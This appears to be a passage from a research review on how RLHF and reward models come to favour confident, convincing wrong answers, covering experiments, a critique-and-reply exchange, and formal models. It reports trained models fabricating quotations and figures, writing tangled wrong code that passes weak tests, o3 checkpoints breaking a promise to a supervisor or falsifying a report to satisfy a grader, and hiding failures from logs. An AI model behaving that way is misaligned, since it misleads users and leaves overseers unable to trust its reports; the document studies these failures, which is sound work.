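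Explanations lowered open models' rejection of wrong answers by about 20 points, a much larger effect than in most proprietary models. Two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. The judges also had to check images, so the results may not carry over to reward models that score only text. Reward models also usually compare two answers, and equal leniency towards both would cancel out. The bias would matter most when only one answer has an explanation, as when a confident wrong answer is compared with a short "I don't know".

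### Disliking doubt and missing errors

Suppose a rater compares two replies about where the botanist was born. One says Lyon and gives a street, and the other says the birthplace is uncertain. The rater might choose Lyon because she doesn't know that the answer is Geneva, or she might know that Lyon is wrong and still choose it because the other reply seems evasive. The reward model gets the same label in both cases, but they need different remedies.

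If raters miss errors, developers can give them more time, better tools or more expertise, or use automatic checks where the answer is easy to verify. Asking these raters to be more tolerant of hedging would help only a little, since they would still think the confident answer was correct. Most of the human evidence concerns raters missing errors. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked errors in assertive answers, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

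If raters or reward models penalize expressions of doubt, fact-checking won't be enough to stop them from favoring confident wrong answers. A rater can know that two answers are equally wrong and still prefer the one without the hedge. Developers would have to tell raters when to reward a hedge, or train the reward model to score bad answers higher when they express low confidence, as Leng and colleagues later did. Their original test is the best evidence for this problem because the two answers differed only in expressed confidence, so a missed error couldn't explain the preference. But it tested reward models, and the evidence that people dislike justified doubt is weaker.

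A direct test would show human raters the correct answer, then ask them to choose between a hedged and an unhedged version of the same wrong answer. If they still preferred the unhedged version, it could not be because they missed the error.

### From a biased reward to a trained model

An audit of raters or reward models shows what training would encourage, but the trained model may not behave that way. Its behaviour also depends on which answers it produces in the first place, how strongly training optimizes for the reward, and what else the reward favours. Strong optimization can amplify even a small bias, but a biased reward can also improve a model that starts out worse.

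When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased: changing an answer to fit the user's beliefs, and repeating the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and adjusted its feedback more to please them. Some of the sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model can't have been its only source.

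They also used the preference model to select answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that the preference model picked from 4,096 attempts were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The preference model reduced sycophancy overall, but its bias made the reduction much smaller than it could have been.

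Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges told to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately only 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play down the same values. With randomly chosen values, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

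Hosking and colleagues compared the assertiveness of answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and Cohere's commercial model Command 52B. At the same rated quality, Llama's answers were more assertive. The researchers called this result preliminary because the models differed in many other ways and Cohere had also used preference scores in training. Command's answers had slightly higher average quality ratings, so a model doesn't have to sound more assertive for people to rate it highly.

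Trained models match the bias in rewards most closely in the confidence they state. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions. One model in each pair had only SFT, and the other also had PPO or DPO. The SFT models used a wide range of scores, while the preference-trained models mostly gave high ones. This change would be expected if training passed on the reward models' bias, but other parts of the training could also have caused it.

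Raters' preference for assertive wording can directly encourage a model to drop its hedges or state a higher percentage, but it can't by itself explain why the tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested gave such high token probabilities to wrong names only a few words long. A reward model scores only the text of an answer, so "Lyon" gets the same score whether the language model assigned it a probability of 60% or 99%.

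## Experiments on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

If a reward model scores answers partly by how convincing they sound, training a language model to score well could produce wrong answers that more people believe. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge a model's answers before and after training. They reported that people accepted far more wrong answers from the trained model. Critics later found faults in one of the study's two tasks, and these faults change what the result means.

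### The two tasks and their rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. $R^*$ is what the developer wants, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R^{\text{human}}$ is a person's judgment made in limited time. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score that training maximizes, usually from a reward model. If the reward model has learned the weaknesses of human judges, training can raise $R^{\text{human}}$ along with $R^{\text{train}}$ while $R^*$ stays the same. Developers who then ask people to rate the new model will see higher ratings even though its answers are no more accurate.

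For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. They cut the four answer options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. For the programming task, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

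The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with PPO. The reading model had two separate PPO runs, one using a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users and the other using a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions.

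The researchers didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). No human preferences enter the reward, so the procedure is closer to RLVR with a weak check than to RLHF, the paper's term for it.

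The evaluators were more careful than typical crowdworkers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training round. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO. They rated their confidence that it was correct in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

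### What the evaluators accepted

Correctness barely changed in any of the three PPO runs, but approval went up in all of them.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

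The last row shows the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the rise can't be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong. Their sampling left about 100 such questions per run.

The other two rows show where the extra approval went. Approving a wrong answer adds to both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right one adds to approval and takes away an error. If correctness stayed exactly the same, then

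$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{approval}} + \Delta_{\text{error}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{right}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{approval}} - \Delta_{\text{error}})$$

where $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ are the changes in approved wrong and approved right answers, as shares of all answers. For programming they come to about 14 points and zero, so essentially all the new approval went to wrong programs. For reading with the general reward model, they are about 8 points and 1 point. With the task-specific one, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right answers fell by about 5, so people became worse at judging both.

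Most evaluators made more errors on the trained model (71% to 90%, depending on the run), so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. They did not put in less effort either. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after PPO, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

This experiment measured the evaluators' confidence. After PPO, evaluators marked more of the wrong reading answers as correct with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that code can fail in ways they haven't tested. Wen and colleagues did not measure token probabilities or count hedges, so the study can't show whether the models themselves became more confident. It also can't show an effect of scale, because it used only one model size for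 each task.

### How the trained models argued

The reading model was already inventing evidence before PPO, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After PPO, the invented evidence was more convincing. One question was about redirecting funds towards open-access journals, and both versions of the model wrongly answered that this would bring publishers more money. The earlier version gave a loose chain of reasoning, while the trained version gave long quotations attributed to named researchers and figures such as $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The figures were for national economies, not publishers' income, so they would not have supported the answer even if they had been real.

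The trained model also quoted genuine lines from a passage that seemed to favour its answer. This is harder to catch, because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it. The model stopped contradicting itself as well. In one case, the earlier version began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and the evaluator noticed. The trained version chose the same wrong option and defended it throughout.

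Wrong programs became harder to recognise in a different way. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. Those tests were simple, like the two that had determined the reward, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's passed 58.3%. The trained model's program was accepted anyway, and the earlier one was rejected because its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

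Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on $R^*$ and had evaluators judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This is the study's best evidence that the reward, rather than PPO itself, made wrong answers more convincing. But on the reading task, $R^*$ depended only on the chosen option, so it did not reward better arguments. Evaluators often found the model's arguments unpersuasive and answered that they were unsure.

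The researchers could not reliably detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a probe that finds flawed code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) in a model deliberately trained to write it on a secret cue, but on their own model the probe was not much better than guessing. Huang and colleagues had some success detecting confident factual errors with classifiers trained on right and wrong answers from the model being tested, whereas this probe was trained on a pair of unrelated yes-or-no statements.

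### Faults in the reading task

The most detailed criticism is Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They wanted to build on the study and first reran its code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, always A or always B. The SFT version, before any PPO, already answered B 88.5% of the time.

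Chandna and colleagues then found the likely reason in the code, which cut every story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge because it could answer at least 92% of the questions from the full stories. For most questions, the trained model could only guess and then make up a justification.

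The reward model had even less information, because the code gave it only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, without the story. It could assess whether an argument sounded plausible, but not whether a quotation was real.

Chandna and colleagues' claim that the paper mentions none of this is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists the reward models' inputs without a passage. But the appendix also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though the code gave that model part of it, so a reader would probably have taken the list as shorthand.

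They then fixed the reading task and trained again, giving the full story to both the language model and the reward model. This meant replacing Llama 2, which can't process long texts, with Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortened stories and a reward model that wasn't given the story.

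| Setup | Accuracy, before → after PPO | Did accuracy fall as the reward rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, Llama 2 | about 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, full stories | 49% → 72% | No |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, missing information restored | little better than chance | No |

With the repairs, PPO made the model much more accurate, the opposite of the original result. (An appendix gives 36% and 70% for the start and end of the training curve, which is also a large gain.)

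### What the critique leaves open

The last row of the table is a problem for both sides. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the reward hacking (rising reward with falling accuracy) was entirely due to the missing information. But in their own third run the information was missing again and the reward hacking did not return, so something about the newer model or the new prompts was enough to stop it. They acknowledge this later and argue, fairly, that it makes the original result look fragile, but that is a different conclusion from the one in their summary. The comparison does clearly show that access to the story raises accuracy by about 20 points.

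The new prompts changed the order of reasoning and answer, and also told the language model that an automatic check would mark which of its quotations came from the story. They told the reward model not to trust unmarked quotations. Fabricated quotations were one of the main ways the original model had misled people. A developer might well add such a check, but it goes beyond fixing a bug, and no run tested its effect separately.

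The critique also used no human evaluators. It counts a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, but the central claim of Wen and colleagues is only that wrong answers become more convincing, which could happen while accuracy stays flat or rises. In the third run, the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, which looks much like the original pattern, where approval rose but correctness did not. In the repaired run, 28% of the final answers were still wrong, and the critique did not test whether people would have believed them more than the wrong answers from before PPO.

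Still, the gain in accuracy might matter more than any loss of this kind. If the false positive rate in the repaired run had risen as much as in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%, each wrong answer would have been more likely to be approved. But people would have approved fewer wrong answers overall, about 20 per hundred questions after PPO compared with about 24 before.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three original runs. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it was missing the same information. Each repaired run took eight large processors about three days. They found milder faults in the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained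 most of the programming result.

### The reply

The original researchers replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading ones can. They said they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters in a hurry can't check a long article for every answer, and because earlier research had used similarly underinformed judges. They also pointed out that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded them for doing so.

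The argument about hurried judges is reasonable up to a point for the reward model. Even with only three minutes, the study's human evaluators could look up quotations in the passage, and they did, but a reward model with no passage can't. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research had help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations.

The argument that raters are hurried doesn't justify shortening the story for the language model. Hurried raters miss errors when they reward answers, but that doesn't explain why the model should be unable to find the right answer. The reply that truncation is common doesn't settle this either, because removing nine-tenths of a text in a reading test is very different from cutting it slightly.

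The reply also calls the study a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build to exhibit a problem so that they can study it. Such research is legitimate, but the paper had presented its training as standard practice, in contrast to earlier work that induced misleading behaviour on purpose. The reading task no longer supports that contrast.

### What survives

People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and nobody has disputed that measurement. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to treating the experiment as representative of ordinary RLHF.

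The reading task is better understood as a test of what happens when the model mostly can't know the right answer and the reward can't distinguish it from wrong ones. The model can then earn more reward almost only by arguing better. Correctness did improve in the control with $R^*$, however, which suggests that these limits were not quite so strict. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could learn something about the right answers from them, and training with the ordinary reward failed to teach it.

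Some ordinary preference training looks like this. In the botanist case, the model has never learned the birthplace, and the reward model receives only the question and the answer. But much of it does not, because the model often has the knowledge to answer correctly and a rater can often tell whether it did. The repaired run suggests that when both have the information they need, PPO mostly teaches the model to answer correctly. If so, the harm from the reward would depend largely on how much of a developer's training data falls into each category, and no developer has published that proportion.

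The programming result is more reliable, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and models could in principle solve them. But it is indirect evidence about preference training, because it shows the effect of a test that is too easy rather than the effect of people's preference for convincing answers.

The objection that the model lacked information does not apply to the shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, because the model often had the relevant facts in its prompt. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. But the customers couldn't check the model's claims, so the reward could not reflect errors in this experiment either.

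### Training models to persuade

If rewarding models for sounding right can make their wrong answers more convincing, rewarding them for changing people's minds should conflict with accuracy more clearly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers then compared participants' opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group. They also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

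In one experiment they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, Llama 3.1 wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the most promising. For comparison, they used SFT to train the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. These are the average effects for the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions:

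| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |

The reward for persuasion reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy dropped much more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so the drop can't be attributed to preference training or to any reward.

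The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and when they made more claims, more of them were wrong. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. That is more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. But the false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, by contrast, invented evidence often convinced the evaluator.

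The study also found that, among open models the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, a tenfold increase in training compute raised persuasion by 1.83 points, and larger models made more accurate claims. The link between size and accuracy did not hold among commercial models, whose training differed. In one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

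This work differs substantially from ordinary preference training. The reward was a change in political opinion rather than a choice between two answers, and the models were instructed to persuade from the start. The reward model only selected among replies and did not change the weights of the model that wrote them. A later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), used reinforcement learning in games based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The reward depended only on how far a message shifted the recipient's belief about whether to convict. Training made Qwen3-4B much more likely to give false information and misrepresent the evidence in these games, especially when the recipient was hard to persuade. Each game had a fixed set of evidence, so invented details were easy to spot.

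### Siding with the grader

A model can learn to write convincing arguments without modeling who will judge them. It would be more worrying if a capable model inferred what its grader rewards and aimed for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

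A model that serves its grader and one that serves its developer behave identically as long as the two want the same thing. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain behaviour, $f$, and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies then do $f$:

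$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the rate of the behaviour, $G$ is what the grader supposedly wants, and $D$ is what the developer supposedly wants. A positive gap means the model's behaviour matches the grader's supposed wishes over the developer's.

In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. One copy of the model had received documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other had received documents stating that it rewards honesty.

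| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so most of the large gap comes from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, gave a similar result. Across 14 tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the gap in the grader's favour also grew during training. The growth was clear on some tests but smaller or uncertain on others.

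Højmark and colleagues warn that with a flawed grader, such a model would pursue what looks correct over what is correct. That would be a more general form of the problem Wen and colleagues described, since the model could adapt to a new judge instead of repeating tricks that worked on an old one. But the study did not measure wrong answers to factual questions, how convincing they were or how confident the model was in them. The documents described an automatic code grader of the kind used in RLVR, not a reward model fitted to human preferences. All the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, on short programming tasks, and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released.

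## Formal accounts of why training favours confident errors

A formal argument states exactly when a reward favours a confident wrong answer. If its assumptions hold, it can show how widely the effect occurs, which experiments on a few models can't. Researchers have proposed several such arguments, which variously explain why a model answers when it could abstain, why it drops its hedges, and why it gives its answers such high token probabilities. Few of these arguments depend on human raters.

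### Scoring that gives nothing for abstaining

Some errors arise before any reward does. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues later generalised this by comparing two tasks, generating true statements and recognising them. Take a mix of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and count a statement as "judged true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

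$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the statements the model generates that are false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the share of the mixed statements that it misclassifies. The term $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the chosen cutoff. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

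Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because if it were large, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the likelier statements together would further reduce the pretraining loss. A model that never errs is still easy to build, since it could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline everything else, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which leaves open why post-training doesn't remove them.

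Kalai and colleagues blame confident errors on the way developers score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any nonzero chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for abstaining, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details.

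A penalty changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t$$

A penalty of 3 corresponds to $t = 0.75$. At 80% confidence, an answer then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but by its own formula that would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

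Kalai and colleagues want test writers to state the threshold in each question. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model will score best under some penalties and a cautious one under others, and only a perfect model can be best under all of them. If the threshold is stated, one model could in principle be best at every threshold, and testers could check whether it becomes more cautious as the threshold rises.

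The argument can explain why models answer instead of abstaining, but not why they leave out hedges, since a grader that checks only for the right name gives "probably Geneva" the same point as "Geneva". It also assumes that benchmark scores influence training, which requires developers to choose their data and methods partly by those scores. They likely do, but this is hard to measure from outside. RLVR creates the incentive directly when its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon declines most of the questions it can't answer.

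### Judges who miss some errors

Preference training has no answer key. The reward depends on whether a judge approves, and judges miss errors. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what follows. An unhedged assertion is right with probability $p$. The judge approves every right assertion and also a share $u$ of the wrong ones, because those errors pass unnoticed. The assertion's chance of approval is then

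$$p + (1-p)\,u$$

Let a hedged answer win approval with probability $h$. The assertion does better when $p$ exceeds $(h-u)/(1-u)$. With $h = 0.5$, the break-even points are:

| Share of errors the judge misses ($u$) | Assertion wins more approval when $p$ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | Always |

In the last row, even an assertion that is certain to be wrong wins approval 60% of the time, and the hedge only 50%.

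Errors that the judge misses also weaken the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer should make answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. If the judge misses 60% of errors and gives each of them a full point, the break-even confidence drops to 37.5%.

Greater capability can raise both $p$ and $u$, since a stronger model is right more often and writes more plausible wrong answers. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on typical questions while $u$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Unnoticed errors fall from 20% of answers to 12%, so users are better off overall. But on a hard question that each model has only a 10% chance of getting right, asserting an answer wins approval 46% of the time for the weaker model, slightly less than hedging, and 64% of the time for the stronger one. Training would therefore favour bluffing over hedging only in the stronger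 model.

The automated judges in *Variation in Verification* rejected a smaller share of stronger models' wrong solutions, which is consistent with $u$ growing with capability. The value of $h$ matters as much and is easier to change. If the judge approved hedges 70% of the time, the break-even point at $u = 0.6$ would return to 0.25.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved that this problem arises more generally. In their model, a person compares two incomplete records of an agent's behaviour, such as logs, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the record that suggests the better outcome. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the person had seen everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks.

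Let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions. Write $J(\pi)$ for its true average value and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average value as the judge sees it. The judge overrates some outcomes and underrates others. If $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the average amount of overrating and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average amount of underrating, then

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

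Now compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best, assuming that neither is both. The one that looks best has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means more overrating, less underrating, or both. Lang and colleagues name the two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the judge overrates the policy more than the reference policy, and the policy looks better as a result.
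- **Overjustification:** the judge underrates the policy less than the reference policy, but the policy's true value is lower.

They illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs graphics software and can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. If the judge tends to assume from the missing trace that the agent never attempted the step, hiding the failure looks better than reporting it. For overjustification, they describe a doctoral student who wastes a weekly meeting by spending all of it proving how much work got done. The supervisor is better informed, but no time is left to plan the next week.

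If a right answer to a factual question is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the average overrating is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, which is $(1-p)u$ in the earlier calculation for a model that always asserts. Deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues fits the definition well, because approval of wrong programs rose while correctness barely changed.

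The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the policy is optimal for a reward learned from unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO. The theorem also assumes that the judge does not know how the agent generally behaves. This matters a great deal, because a judge who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would discount its tricks, and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ would equal $J$. More comparisons alone would not help. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log with or without the suppressed messages, so no amount of data can reveal how much the judge would mind the suppression.

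The result is also weaker than its title suggests. A policy can satisfy the theorem through overjustification alone, by giving tedious but accurate answers. Confident errors are one way to exploit a judge with a partial view, but the theorem does not show that training will produce them.

### How a small preference becomes a large change

A bias in the reward need not produce an equally small bias in the model. For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

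$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is again the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the drift penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must equal the same constant $c$ for every answer:

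$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta = c$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the exact solution on which DPO is built:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

$Z$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. If assertions receive $\Delta r$ more reward than hedges, training multiplies the odds of an assertion over a hedge by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

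Suppose that, on some kind of question, the starting model asserts an answer 30% of the time and hedges otherwise, and half its assertions are right. If the judge misses 40% of errors, assertions win approval 70% of the time. Hedges win 50%, so the reward gap is 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of asserting by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 3:7 to about 3.2:1, so the model now asserts 76% of the time. Wrong assertions rise from 15% of responses to 38%. If the judge had caught every error, assertions and hedges would both have won approval half the time, and the model would still assert 30% of the time.

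The penalty weight has a large effect on the outcome:

| Penalty weight ($\beta$) | Assertions after training, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

Even a weak preference among raters can produce this gap. If the reward is a Bradley-Terry score, a gap of 0.2 means raters prefer the assertion in only 55% of comparisons.

Training usually stops well short of this optimum. When Huang and colleagues lowered the penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.05 in single-pass DPO runs on Mistral-7B, confident errors rose only from 1,595 to 1,701. This rise is consistent with the formula but far smaller than the increases in the table.

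### The condition for sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same optimum to work out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be the factor by which the reward reweights it. The change in the rate of agreement is

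$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(A, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance is positive, and sycophancy therefore rises, exactly when agreeing answers have higher weights on average than the other answers the starting model would give. The algebra works for any property of an answer, so $A$ could equally mean "wrong and unhedged".

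If the starting model agrees with probability $q$, and agreeing and correcting answers have average weights $m_1$ and $m_0$, the change becomes

$$\frac{q(1-q)(m_1 - m_0)}{q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0}$$

In the assertion example, $q$ is 0.3 and $m_1$ is 7.4 times $m_0$, which gives the same rise of 46 points.

Under the formula, training can make a behaviour more common even when its average reward is lower than the alternative's. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.4 and 10% score 1.0. Corrections score better on average (0.5 against 0.46), so a developer who compared only averages would expect training to reduce sycophancy. With a penalty weight of 1, agreement falls very slightly, from 30% to 29.6%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it rises to 87%, because the agreeing answers that score 1.0 dominate the weighted average. The equivalent for confident errors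 would be a rare style of argument that the reward model scores very highly.

The factor $q(1-q)$ limits the effect. It is close to zero when the starting model almost never endorses the false belief, so an ordinary reward gap amplifies that belief very little.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap to the raters. If the reward model fits their choices perfectly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement is positive. It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer agreement 55% to 45% in nine out of ten pairs but prefer the correction 95% to 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds is negative and the reward favours correction. The result still holds for an imperfect fit if the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's error.

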